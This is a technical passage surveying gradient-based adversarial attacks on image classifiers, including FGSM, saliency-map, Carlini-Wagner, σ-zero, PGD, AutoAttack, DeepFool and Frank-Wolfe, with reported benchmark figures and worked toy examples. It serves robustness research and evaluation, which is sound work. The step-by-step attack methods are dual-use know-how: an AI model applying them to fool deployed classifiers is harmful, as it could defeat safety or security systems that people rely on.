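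The effect also depends on the signs of the changes. If the attacker moved every pixel by $\varepsilon$ but chose each sign by coin toss, most of the contributions would cancel. The loss would typically change by about $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$, which for 784 pixels is 1/28 of the change with the right signs, and it would fall as often as it rose.

### The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method applies the best L∞ step to a neural network as if the network were linear. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote it as

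$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

where $y$ is the correct class. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss of the target class and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Either way, the attack takes one gradient computation and has no search.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, no other perturbation of the same L∞ size raises the loss more. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the method raised the classifier's error rate on MNIST 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. On the full MNIST test set, with the same $\varepsilon$, a softmax classifier with no hidden layers had an error rate of 99.9% and an average confidence of 79.3% in its answers. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%.

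A quarter of the full range is a large change for a pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it was acceptable because MNIST pixels are nearly all either black or white, so people can still read the digits. Their other examples used smaller steps. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of CIFAR-10 images, whose preprocessed values had a standard deviation of about 0.5. For GoogLeNet, which classifies photographs, they changed the classification of one image with a step of 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record.

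"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tests how much the signs matter. A maxout network trained on digits with $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ added at random to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of fast-gradient-sign examples, compared with 89.4% without such training. The noise had the same L∞ size as the attack, but training on random signs gave almost no protection against signs chosen from the gradient.

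The toy table shows why the distillation paper was wrong to describe this method as minimising Euclidean distance. The sign step needs an L2 length of 0.080 to cross the boundary, while a step along the gradient needs only 0.073. In general, the sign step is longer than necessary by a factor of $\sqrt{n}\,\|g\|_2/\|g\|_1$, which is 1 only if all the sensitivities have the same magnitude. If 78 of 784 pixels shared nearly all the sensitivity equally, the sign step would be about three times as long as necessary, because it would move the other 706 pixels just as far for almost no gain.

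The method also does not find the smallest L∞ perturbation for a real network, because the gradient changes as the input moves. Carlini and Wagner tested it in targeted form, searching for the smallest $\varepsilon$ that produced the chosen answer. On MNIST, it always reached the easiest of the nine wrong classes, at an average $\varepsilon$ of 0.22, compared with 0.13 for their own L∞ attack. It reached a randomly chosen target on only 42% of images, however large $\varepsilon$ was, and never reached the hardest target. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it reached a random target 2% of the time. Taking many small sign steps raised the MNIST figures to 100% and the ImageNet figure to 99%, which suggests that the single step fails because it relies on one gradient for the whole distance, not because it uses signs.

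### The saliency-map attack

The saliency-map attack of Papernot and colleagues aims for few changed features and a chosen target class $t$. It starts from the Jacobian of the outputs $F_j$ and gives each feature a saliency, a measure of how useful it would be to increase that feature:

$$S_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\;\Big|\sum_{j\neq t}\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\Big|$$

The saliency is zero if the target derivative is negative or if the sum of the other classes' derivatives is positive. A feature is therefore useful only if increasing it raises the target's output without raising the total of the other outputs. Multiplying the two quantities favours features that strongly raise the target's output and strongly lower that total. To find features worth decreasing, the attacker reverses both sign conditions.

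Papernot and colleagues found that very few single pixels met both conditions, so they selected pixels in pairs. For each pair, they add the two target derivatives to get $\alpha$ and the derivatives of all other classes to get $\beta$. They choose the pair with the largest $-\alpha\beta$, subject to $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta < 0$.

In their example, one pixel has a target derivative of 5 and a sum of 0.1 over the other classes, and it fails because that sum is positive. A second pixel has −0.5 and −6, so it would lower the other classes sharply but would also slightly lower the target. Each makes up for the other's small defect, so together they have $\alpha = 4.5$ and $\beta = -5.9$, which satisfies both conditions and gives a score of 26.55. Larger groups would give more flexibility, but the number of combinations grows with every pixel added to the group.

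The attack sets the chosen pair of pixels to the maximum value of 1 and permanently removes them from the search. It then recomputes the Jacobian and repeats the process until the network outputs the target class or the number of changed pixels reaches a cap.

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on 30,000 MNIST digits, with each of the nine wrong classes as a target, making 270,000 attempts. They let the attack change at most 14.5% of the pixels, or 112 in practice. It succeeded in 97.10% of attempts, and the successful ones changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, about 32 out of 784. Including the failures raises the average to 4.44%. Raising the cap further increased the success rate only slightly.

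The cap also roughly matches how much distortion people can tolerate and still read the digits. In an online test with 184 participants, people correctly classified about 90% of the altered digits when no more than 14.29% of the pixels had changed, compared with 95.3% for unaltered digits in a separate group. When more pixels had changed, accuracy fell to 71%. These perturbations are small only in that people can still usually read the digit, since the altered pixels were plainly visible.

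Decreasing pixel values instead of increasing them succeeded in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing ink takes away information the network needs to be confident of a new answer. Another possible explanation is the limit on each feature, since most of an MNIST image is black and a pixel at 0 cannot go any lower. The difficulty of different targets is also consistent with this limit. When the attack could only add ink, the digits 1 and 7 were the hardest to imitate, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy.

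The first saliency map gives some indication of how hard an attack will be. Papernot and colleagues measured the share of zeros in this map and called it the adversarial distance from the image to the target class. Averaged over 1,000 images, the distances varied across pairs of classes in much the same way as the difficulty they measured by running the attacks.

They also ran the attack on a completely black image, once for each digit. For the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5, the result was a recognisable digit, which they took as a sign that the saliency map finds features relevant to the class. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their own attacks, and none of the results looked like digits, so evidently an image doesn't have to resemble a digit for the network to classify it as one.

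### Scores or logits

The selection rule has two conditions and a product, but with softmax scores most of this machinery is redundant. The scores always add up to 1, so whatever the target gains, the other classes lose:

$$\sum_{j\neq t}\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} = -\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}$$

Both conditions then require only that the target derivative be positive, and the saliency is its square, $(\partial F_t/\partial x_i)^2$. Squaring positive numbers does not change their order, so the rule picks the feature with the largest target derivative. For a pair, the score is the square of the two derivatives' sum, so the best pair consists of the two features with the largest target derivatives. Pairing can no longer compensate for a pixel that narrowly fails one condition, because every pixel meets both conditions or neither. The numbers in the example with 5 and 0.1 could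 not come from softmax scores, because they do not sum to zero.

Papernot and colleagues wrote their formulas for the network's probabilities but applied them to the logits. Logits have no fixed sum, so raising the target's logit need not lower the others, and the separate conditions are therefore not redundant. When the group tested its distillation defence, however, it differentiated the softmax scores instead, as Carlini and Wagner confirmed with the researchers.

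The reason Papernot and colleagues gave for preferring logits is that softmax produces extreme derivatives. But most of that distortion does not affect the choice of pixel. Written out in terms of the logits, the target derivative is

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x_i} = p_t\Big(\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_j p_j\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\Big)$$

The factor $p_t$ may be tiny, but it is the same for every pixel, so it does not change their order unless it rounds to zero. The sum inside the brackets weights each class by its score, so classes with very low scores contribute little.

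The logit version counts all non-target classes equally, which Carlini and Wagner regard as a flaw. Suppose changing a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15. If the other logits stay the same, the attack rejects the pixel, even though the unlikely class would still have a score of practically zero.

Experiments give a mixed answer on which layer works better. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, compared the two versions on their own networks. For each image, they reported the target class that needed the fewest changes, so their results are closest to Carlini and Wagner's figures for the easiest target:

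| Average number of changed features, easiest target | Logits | Softmax scores |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini and Wagner | 20 | 17 |
| MNIST, Wiyatno and Xu | 52.0 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner | 20 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, Wiyatno and Xu | 42.2 | 15.5 |

On MNIST, both groups needed fewer changes with softmax scores. On CIFAR-10 their results conflict, and Carlini and Wagner's gap widens to 58 changes against 110 for random targets. The networks and implementations differed, so neither result is conclusive, but the claim that logits are generally better has weak support.

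Wiyatno and Xu also removed the attack's need for a target and its fixed direction of change. Their maximal version considers every class and both directions at every step. On MNIST it changed an average of 14.9 pixels, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives as 1.9% of the image. When they changed pixels in steps of 0.1 and allowed no pixel to change by more than 0.5, the average rose to 31.5 pixels, but the L2 size fell from 3.04 to 1.71. A tighter limit on each feature spreads the perturbation over more features, as in the toy example.

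### Searching for pairs in large images

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels and about 307,000 pairs of pixels. A computer can score them all quickly, although *Adversarial-Playground* (2017) identifies this search as the slowest part of the attack. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, so a 299 × 299 colour photograph, with 268,203 colour values, has about 36 billion pairs. Carlini and Wagner put the work at $2^{36}$, or about 69 billion, per step and therefore recorded a success rate of 0% on ImageNet. They found that the success rate dropped dramatically without the pair search.

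They entered 0% for the softmax version too. By the reduction above, that version does not need to compare pairs, since one pass through the list finds the two largest derivatives. The extra computation comes from how programmers implemented the rule, not from the rule itself.

*Adversarial-Playground* speeds up the logit version by first shortlisting promising features. Shortlisting 15% of the features kept the success rate about the same and could halve the attack's running time. But a shortlist that is a fixed share of the image grows with the image, so the work remains quadratic. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020) introduced two modified saliency maps. It reported that, in tests on more than 790,000 images, targeted attacks using these maps were faster and more effective than the original. These attacks changed more pixels than Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack but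 ran over 50 times faster on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner's attack avoids pairs by starting with every pixel free to change and then fixing pixels one at a time. It first uses their L2 attack to find an adversarial example. It then multiplies each pixel's sensitivity by the change made to that pixel, giving $g_i\delta_i$, to estimate how much the change contributes. The attack permanently restores the pixel that contributes least to its original value. It runs the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution, and repeats the process until the L2 attack can no longer find an adversarial example.

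Both factors in that estimate matter. Choosing the pixel with the smallest change $\delta_i$ and ignoring sensitivity left 1.5 times as many changed pixels. With the full estimate, the attack changed an average of 16 pixels for a random target on MNIST, compared with 45 for the better saliency-map version. On ImageNet, it reached every target and changed an average of 410 pixels for a random one, less than half a percent of the image. Carlini and Wagner describe the attack as the first published L0 attack to reach chosen targets on that dataset.

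### Smoothing the count of changed features

Adding or removing pixels a few at a time is slow, and gradient descent cannot minimise L0 directly. The count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a feature changes at all and stays at 1 however much further the feature moves, so its derivative is useless. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced it with a smooth approximation:

$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}$$

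With their value of $\sigma = 0.001$, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 of a feature, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The attack minimises this count, divided by the number of features, together with a loss based on the logit difference. The loss is at least 1 while the model still answers correctly and drops to 0 once it is wrong. In effect, the attack first changes the input until the model makes a mistake, then reduces the number of changes, and returns to the first step if the model becomes correct again.

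The smooth count alone leaves tiny changes on every feature, so Cinà and colleagues set every change below a threshold to exactly zero after each step. The threshold starts at 0.3. It rises while the image is adversarial, which removes more changes, and falls while the image is not.

Each colour value counts as a separate feature, so a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. On one model trained to resist attacks, σ-zero succeeded with a median of 11 changed values, while the fast minimum-norm attack, a general method for several norms, needed 26. On the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison, σ-zero needed 32 and the fast minimum-norm attack 52. The closest competitor starts from an image the model already misclassifies and works back towards the original. Its medians on the same two models were 16 and 34, but on an ordinary ImageNet network it took 232 seconds per image, compared with 1.2 seconds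 for σ-zero.

Another way to avoid the awkward L0 count is to use an L1 budget, since the best single L1 step changes only one feature. But over many steps on a curved loss, the most sensitive feature keeps changing, so the total perturbation spreads across more features. In the same comparison, an L1-based attack changed a median of 90 values on the model where σ-zero changed 11, and 800 on the model where σ-zero changed 32.

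*Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares an L1 attack with one that uses a norm very close to L1 but a different optimiser. The L1 attack changed more features on most models, although it was sparser by another measure. The number of features an attack changes evidently depends on the optimiser as well as the norm.

### Sparse attacks in 2025 and 2026

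Later work also addresses what should count as one change. A colour pixel has three values, and an attacker who can alter a pixel can usually alter all three. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) extends the smoothed count to single values, whole pixels and groups of pixels, and controls how much each pixel may change.

Most evaluations of whole-pixel attacks fix the number of changed pixels in advance, and often the only other limit is the valid range of pixel values. An early method, PGD₀, takes a gradient step on the whole image and then keeps only the permitted number of pixels. According to *SegPAR* (2026), PGD₀ tends to get stuck in local optima. Its successor, sparse projected gradient descent (sPGD), stores the size of every possible change in one table and a mask of which pixels to change in another, and adjusts both by gradient steps.

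The standard test in 2026 is sparse-AutoAttack, which combines two versions of sPGD with Sparse-RS, a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the three attacks succeeds. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) shows why testers need both kinds of attack. On CIFAR-10 models trained against sPGD, sPGD failed on 75–84% of the images and random search failed on 35–61%. On one ImageNet model, where the attacks could change at most 50 pixels, sPGD did better, failing on 30.5% of the images compared with 40.3% for random search.

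That paper also ranks σ-zero much lower than Cinà and colleagues do. They found it better than sPGD and Sparse-RS in 17 of 18 comparisons at fixed budgets. In the 2026 tests on CIFAR-10 models from a public collection of robust classifiers, σ-zero and PGD₀ failed on between 1.8 and 5.8 times as many images as sparse-AutoAttack. The two results do not strictly conflict, because the tests differed. Cinà and colleagues counted colour values and gave the attacks 1,000 steps, or 2,000 for Sparse-RS. The later tests counted whole pixels, allowed 10,000 steps and compared σ-zero with three attacks combined. σ-zero is also built to minimise the number of changes, which is a slightly different task from succeeding with a given number. The later result is more relevant to a tester with a fixed pixel budget and plenty of computing time.

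The larger difficulty is that a full pixel change is a large step. The error of the linear approximation at the start of this section depends on how curved the loss is, and it can exceed the predicted gain when a pixel goes from black to white. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares the predicted effect of changing one more pixel with the true effect on the margin, which is the correct logit minus the strongest wrong one, at points that a search visits. The correlation was 0.10 to 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 models and −0.21 to 0.04 on ImageNet. On two robust ImageNet networks, the top 0.1% of pixels by predicted benefit made the attack worse on average. A rule that always takes the top-ranked pixel, as the saliency-map attack does, would do badly there.

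The gradient is more useful for other choices. Once a pixel is chosen, the signs of its three derivatives can be used to decide which colour channels to set to 0 and which to 1. This gave the best of the eight possible combinations in 26–36% of cases on the robust CIFAR-10 models and 15–23% on ImageNet, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The gradient is also better at identifying pixels to remove than pixels to add. The product of sensitivity and existing change, essentially the quantity that Carlini and Wagner used, had a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 with the true effect of removal on four robust ImageNet models. For pixels to add, the correlation was only 0.06 to 0.12.

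The paper's own attack, gradient-guided random search, follows from these measurements. It keeps the number of changed pixels at the permitted limit and swaps some of them at each step. It draws the new pixels at random with a mild preference for those the gradient ranks highly, and the pixels to remove with a stronger preference for those that seem to contribute least. The signs of the gradient set the new colours. The attack then runs the model and keeps the swap only if the loss has improved. Until it accepts a swap, it does not propose the same pixel twice unless it runs short of candidates.

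Checking the true loss mattered most. When the attack accepted every swap unchecked, it failed on 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points more images. A simplified calculation in the paper shows how a search can succeed even if the gradient is useless. It assumes 1,024 pixels, 50 of them helpful, and an attacker who may change 20 pixels and needs 10 of the helpful ones. Accepting every random choice would succeed at most about once in 70 million steps, while keeping only improvements would take about 300 steps.

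In 17 of 18 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the new attack beat sparse-AutoAttack or came within one percentage point of it, and in 8 it was significantly stronger. It needed 3 units of computation per image, compared with up to 7 for sparse-AutoAttack. The developers ran these tests themselves, on untargeted attacks against image classifiers with no limit on how much a chosen pixel may change.

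## Repeating the two steps

Most gradient attacks repeat the two steps, because a gradient describes a model only near the input where the attacker computed it. For the toy classifier this makes no difference, since its sensitivities are (4, −3, 2, 1) everywhere. Adding a single ReLU is enough to defeat a one-step attack:

$$s' = s + 10\,\max(0,\; 0.465 - x_1)$$

At the starting point, $x_1$ is 0.5, so the extra term is zero and the output and sensitivities are the same as before. Based on the gradient, the best L∞ step with a budget of 0.05 should lower the output from 0.40 to −0.10. But that step takes $x_1$ to 0.45, where the ReLU adds 0.15, so the output is 0.05 and the answer is still A. Below 0.465, the sensitivity to $x_1$ is 4 − 10 = −6, so lowering $x_1$ any further raises the output.

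An attacker who moves each feature by only 0.01 at a time, and recomputes the gradient after every move, can correct for this:

| Step | $x_1$ | Change in each other feature | $s'$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 | A |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.30 | A |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.20 | A |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.10 | A |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.05 | A |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.05 | −0.02 | B |

After step 4, the attacker finds that the sensitivity to $x_1$ has changed sign, so in step 5 the attacker raises $x_1$ and keeps moving the other features as before. This gives the answer B within the same budget.

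### How linear are neural networks?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave almost linearly, in which case one step should do nearly as well as many. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, so one way to test the claim is to count the pieces between an image and its adversarial version. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) devised an algorithm that finds exactly where a network passes from one piece to the next along a straight line. They drew one line from each test image to a version that the fast gradient sign method had altered to fool the network, and another to a version with random changes of the same size.

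The lines to the adversarial images crossed many pieces. In one comparison on normally trained networks, the line in the gradient-sign direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as the random line. The ratio was at most 0.99 for a quarter of the lines and at least 1.76 for another quarter.

Neighbouring pieces can have almost the same slope, so this count does not show how much the gradient changes. Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the rest of the line, and found an average error of more than 250%. They concluded that their results falsify the assumption behind the linear explanation. The results rule out the strict version, in which an image and its adversarial counterpart lie on the same linear piece, but they acknowledge that the explanation does not depend on that version. The 250% error is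 also evidence against the looser version, although a few images with very small starting gradients could inflate the average. All the gradient-sign lines in the test ended in a misclassification. A single step can evidently succeed even if the gradient changes a great deal along the way, perhaps because the step uses only the gradient's signs.

Networks trained to resist attacks had as few as one-fifth as many linear pieces for the same change in input. This is some evidence against the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, but it doesn't establish whether having fewer pieces makes a network robust.

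*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) measures how quickly the gradient turns during an attack on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. It compares successive gradients by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The attack had an L∞ budget of 0.1 and moved each pixel by 0.025 per step. At the first step, the average similarity was 0.76 for a network trained on adversarial examples with a budget of 0.1, but only 0.20 for one trained with a budget of 0.2. The two networks have the same architecture, so an attacker can't tell from a model's architecture how far one gradient will remain useful.

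### Projected gradient descent

Madry and colleagues proposed projected gradient descent (PGD) in 2017 as an extension of the fast gradient sign method. Under an L∞ budget it works as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the budget by drawing each $\delta_i$ uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, $g = \nabla_x L(x+\delta, y)$.
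3. Take a step of size $\alpha$ in the direction of the signs: $\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$.
4. Project the result back into the budget. Any $\delta_i$ above $\varepsilon$ becomes $\varepsilon$, and any below $-\varepsilon$ becomes $-\varepsilon$. Then move any feature of $x+\delta$ that is outside its valid range back to the nearest valid value.
5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 for a fixed number of steps.

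Line 2 estimates sensitivity, and lines 3 and 4 select the perturbation. The untargeted attack increases the loss, despite its name. Biggio and colleagues had already used the same cycle in 2013.

Other norms change lines 3 and 4. Under L2, the attacker steps along $g/\|g\|_2$ and projects by shrinking the perturbation to length $\varepsilon$ if it is longer. Under L1, the projection has no simple formula and requires a special procedure. Taking signs, or dividing by the length of the gradient, keeps the step the same size whether the loss is steep or flat. Without this, the attack would barely move where the gradient is small.

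The projection lets some features keep moving after others have reached their limit. In step 6 of the toy attack, for example, $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ would stay at a change of 0.05, while $x_1$ could still move in either direction.

### Choosing the step size

With $T$ steps of size $\alpha$, a feature can move at most $\alpha T$, so an attack with small steps may leave part of its budget unused. This happened in a study of cybersecurity classifiers, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* by Rajhans and Khawarev (2026). They attacked a small neural network that detects network intrusions, using the same model and gradient computation throughout and changing only the steps. They averaged the network's accuracy over L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.30, measured in standard deviations of each feature. A lower average means a stronger attack:

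| Attack | Furthest the steps can move a feature | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One full-budget step | the whole budget | 0.713 |
| 10 steps of 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| 10 steps of 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| 10 steps of 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| 10 steps of 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| 10 steps of 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

Ten steps of 0.01 were weaker than one full step because they add up to only 0.10, less than the budget in six of the ten settings tested. PGD overtakes the single step only once its steps are large enough to cover 0.30. Rajhans and Khawarev instead attribute PGD's weakness to clipping at small budgets, and they regard the effect as specific to normalised tabular data. But they treat ten steps of 0.01 as adding up to 0.30, and the limit $\alpha T$ (step size times number of steps) applies to any data.

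They recommend a step of $\varepsilon/T$, which lets a feature just reach its limit if its gradient never changes sign. If the feature moves the wrong way even once, it can no longer reach the correct limit. Durgule instead used 20 steps of $0.25\varepsilon$, enough for a feature to cross from one limit to the other and back. Large steps can jump past a narrow region where the attack would succeed, which is why many attacks begin with large steps and then shrink them.

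### Momentum and restarts

On a rugged loss surface, the gradient can change direction at every step and send the attack back and forth. In 2018 Dong and colleagues added momentum, a running total of past gradients that cancels some of these changes:

$$m \leftarrow \mu m + \frac{g}{\|g\|_1}, \qquad \delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m)$$

The constant $\mu$ sets how much of the old total carries over. Momentum can also delay a necessary change of direction. With $\mu = 1$, the attack on the modified toy classifier keeps lowering $x_1$ for three steps after the sensitivity to $x_1$ has changed sign, and succeeds at step 8 instead of step 5.

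PGD climbs towards a high point of the loss near its starting position, which may not be the highest one within the perturbation budget. The attacker can therefore use random restarts, running PGD several times from different random positions and keeping the best result for each image. Madry and colleagues found that many starts ended at similarly high losses, and took this as evidence that PGD comes close to the highest loss that any gradient-based attack can reach. Five runs need five times as many gradients as one, so an attacker with a fixed amount of computation has to choose between more starts and more steps.

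### Auto-PGD and AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD so that testers would not have to choose a step size. It begins with a step of $2\varepsilon$, large enough to carry a feature across its whole permitted range, and adds some momentum by mixing a quarter of the previous move into each new one. The attack reviews its progress at set checkpoints, which in a run of 100 steps come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70 and so on. It halves the step size at a checkpoint in either of two cases:

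- Fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since.

After halving the step, the attack returns to the best point found so far. It therefore searches widely at first and more finely later. This version of PGD did better than the standard ones in Croce and Hein's comparison of losses.

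AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one using cross-entropy loss and the other a targeted form of DLR loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses the model's scores but not its gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail, so a flaw in one is less likely to make a model look more robust than it is.

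The standard version of AutoAttack assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same input. Some models contain deliberate randomness, so a gradient from a single run may be a poor guide to their average behaviour. Another version of AutoAttack averages each gradient over many runs, which improves sensitivity estimation without changing the selection rule. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) used this version with 20 runs per gradient on a network with randomly initialised internal states. They reported 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an L∞ budget of 8/255, but cautioned against comparing this directly with results from the standard version.

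### Looking for the smallest perturbation

PGD limits the perturbation to a budget that the attacker sets in advance. Minimum-norm attacks instead search for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction, so the perturbation's size depends on each image's distance to the decision boundary.

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published in 2016, pretends in every round that the model is linear and jumps to where the boundary would then be. If $y$ is the current class, the estimated L2 distance to the boundary with class $i$ is

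$$d_i = \frac{z_y - z_i}{\|\nabla_x(z_y - z_i)\|_2}$$

DeepFool picks the class with the smallest $d_i$ and moves that far against the gradient of $z_y - z_i$. If the predicted class has not changed, it repeats the calculation from the new point. On the original toy classifier, one round finds the smallest L2 step to the boundary, and a slight overshoot carries the input across it. On a real network, DeepFool stops soon after it first crosses the boundary and does not look for a closer crossing.

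Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack puts size and misclassification into a single objective:

$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\max\big(z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i,\; 0\big)$$

They minimise the objective with Adam, an optimiser widely used for training networks, and keep pixels valid by writing each one as $\tfrac12(\tanh w + 1)$ and optimising $w$. In the gradient of the objective with respect to $\delta$, the term $2\delta$ pulls each feature back towards its original value, and $c$ times the gradient of the logit difference pushes the input towards the boundary.

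In the toy classifier, the constant $c$ determines whether the attack reaches the decision boundary. While the classifier still answers A, the two parts of the objective balance at $\delta = -\tfrac{c}{2}(4, -3, 2, 1)$. With $c = 0.02$, this lowers $s$ only to 0.10 and the attack fails. Once $c$ reaches about 0.027, the minimum lies on the boundary, at the smallest L2 perturbation that reaches it. On a neural network, too large a $c$ lets the misclassification term dominate, so the perturbation tends to be larger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore run the optimisation several times, raising $c$ after a failure and lowering it after a success.

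The decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN), which Rony and colleagues published in 2019, avoids these repeated runs. At each step, it uses the normalised gradient to adjust the direction of $\delta$ and then sets its length separately. The next perturbation is 5% shorter if the current input is adversarial and 5% longer if it isn't. In the original toy classifier, the boundary is 0.0730 away along the best direction. Starting with that direction and a length of 0.080, the attack succeeds at 0.0760, fails at 0.0722, then succeeds at 0.0758. It keeps the shortest successful perturbation. Since each change in length depends only on whether the last attempt worked, there is no constant like $c$ to find.

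### Where the two steps run together

The distinction between estimating sensitivities and using them is clear in PGD but less clear with momentum. The running total can count as an estimate of the model's average sensitivity along the recent path, which belongs to the first step, or as a rule for using several estimates, which belongs to the second. Adam keeps running averages of both the gradients and their squares, and uses them to scale each feature's change. With momentum or Adam, two attacks at the same point with identical current sensitivities can choose different changes because they took different paths there.

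Carlini and Wagner's objective also mixes the two steps, because its gradient includes the term $2\delta$, which reflects the attacker's preference for a small perturbation and not the model's sensitivity. Auto-PGD also uses whether the loss has risen, and DDN uses whether the current input already fools the model. The two-step account leaves out both kinds of information. It still describes what gradient attacks have in common, but much of the difference between weak and strong attacks comes from the information they keep from earlier rounds.

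### Changing only the update rule

PGD takes a step and then repairs any violation of the budget. Frank–Wolfe methods, an older family of optimisation algorithms, never leave the budget. In every round the attacker computes $v$, the best single step for the whole budget under the chosen norm, and moves part of the way from the current perturbation towards it:

$$\delta_{k+1} = (1-\gamma_k)\,\delta_k + \gamma_k v, \qquad \gamma_k = \frac{2}{k+2}$$

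The first round, with $k=0$, moves all the way to $v$. The second moves two thirds of the way to the new $v$, and the third moves halfway. Both $\delta_k$ and $v$ lie within the budget, so every point between them does too, and the attack needs no projection.

*Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) compares this rule with PGD under L1 budgets, using cross-entropy loss for both. Without an attack, a ResNet-56 network was 94.37% accurate on CIFAR-10. Ten iterations with an L1 budget of 64/255 reduced its accuracy to 94.19% with PGD and 92.08% with Frank–Wolfe. On average, PGD changed 2,957 of an image's 3,072 colour values, and Frank–Wolfe changed fewer than three.

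The sparsity differs because the best L1 step puts the entire budget into one feature. PGD spread the same total over almost the whole image, an average of less than 0.0001 per value. An ordinary 8-bit image file couldn't store changes that small, because its smallest increment is about 0.004.

Repeating the two steps added almost nothing on logistic regression, where the gradient changes little. With an L1 budget of 0.5 on MNIST, Frank–Wolfe lowered accuracy from 92.68% to 87.22% after one iteration and to 87.21% after three. On ResNet-56, increasing the number of iterations from one to ten lowered accuracy from 92.88% to 92.08%. Momentum and a variant that can undo earlier choices made hardly any difference there.

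These results reflect a poor L1 step more than a problem with projection in general. Korotkova and Katrutsa did not test the version of Auto-PGD designed for L1, which also projects. They report that PGD took about 100 times as long as Frank–Wolfe on ResNet-56, but on a larger network, five iterations took 2.09 seconds with PGD and 1.94 seconds with Frank–Wolfe. The implementation probably accounts for most of the gap on ResNet-56.

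### Comparing complete attacks

Researchers usually test a new attack on their own choice of models, with their own limits on computation. In *AttackBench* (2025), Cinà, Rony and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. They allowed each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, and recorded the smallest successful perturbation it found. For fixed-budget attacks such as PGD, they searched for the smallest $\varepsilon$ that worked.

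The benchmark ranks attacks by how close they come to the best result that any of them achieved on each image. For one model, the score is

$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

where $\rho$ is the model's accuracy without an attack and $\varepsilon_0$ is the smallest budget at which the combined attacks reduce accuracy to zero. $A$ is the area under the curve of accuracy against budget, up to $\varepsilon_0$, for the attack being scored, and $A^*$ is the same area for the combined attacks. An attack that always matches the best result scores 100%. The highest averages were:

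| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | Auto-PGD, 98.0% |
| L2 | DDN and Auto-PGD, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% |
| L∞ | targeted Auto-PGD, 97.6% | targeted Auto-PGD, 99.2% |

PDPGD adjusts the balance between loss and perturbation size during the attack instead of restarting with a new constant. On CIFAR-10, the fast gradient sign method scored 62.9% under L∞, even with a search over $\varepsilon$, while PGD scored 93.2%. One implementation of DeepFool scored 40.6% under L2, though it took less than a tenth of DDN's time.

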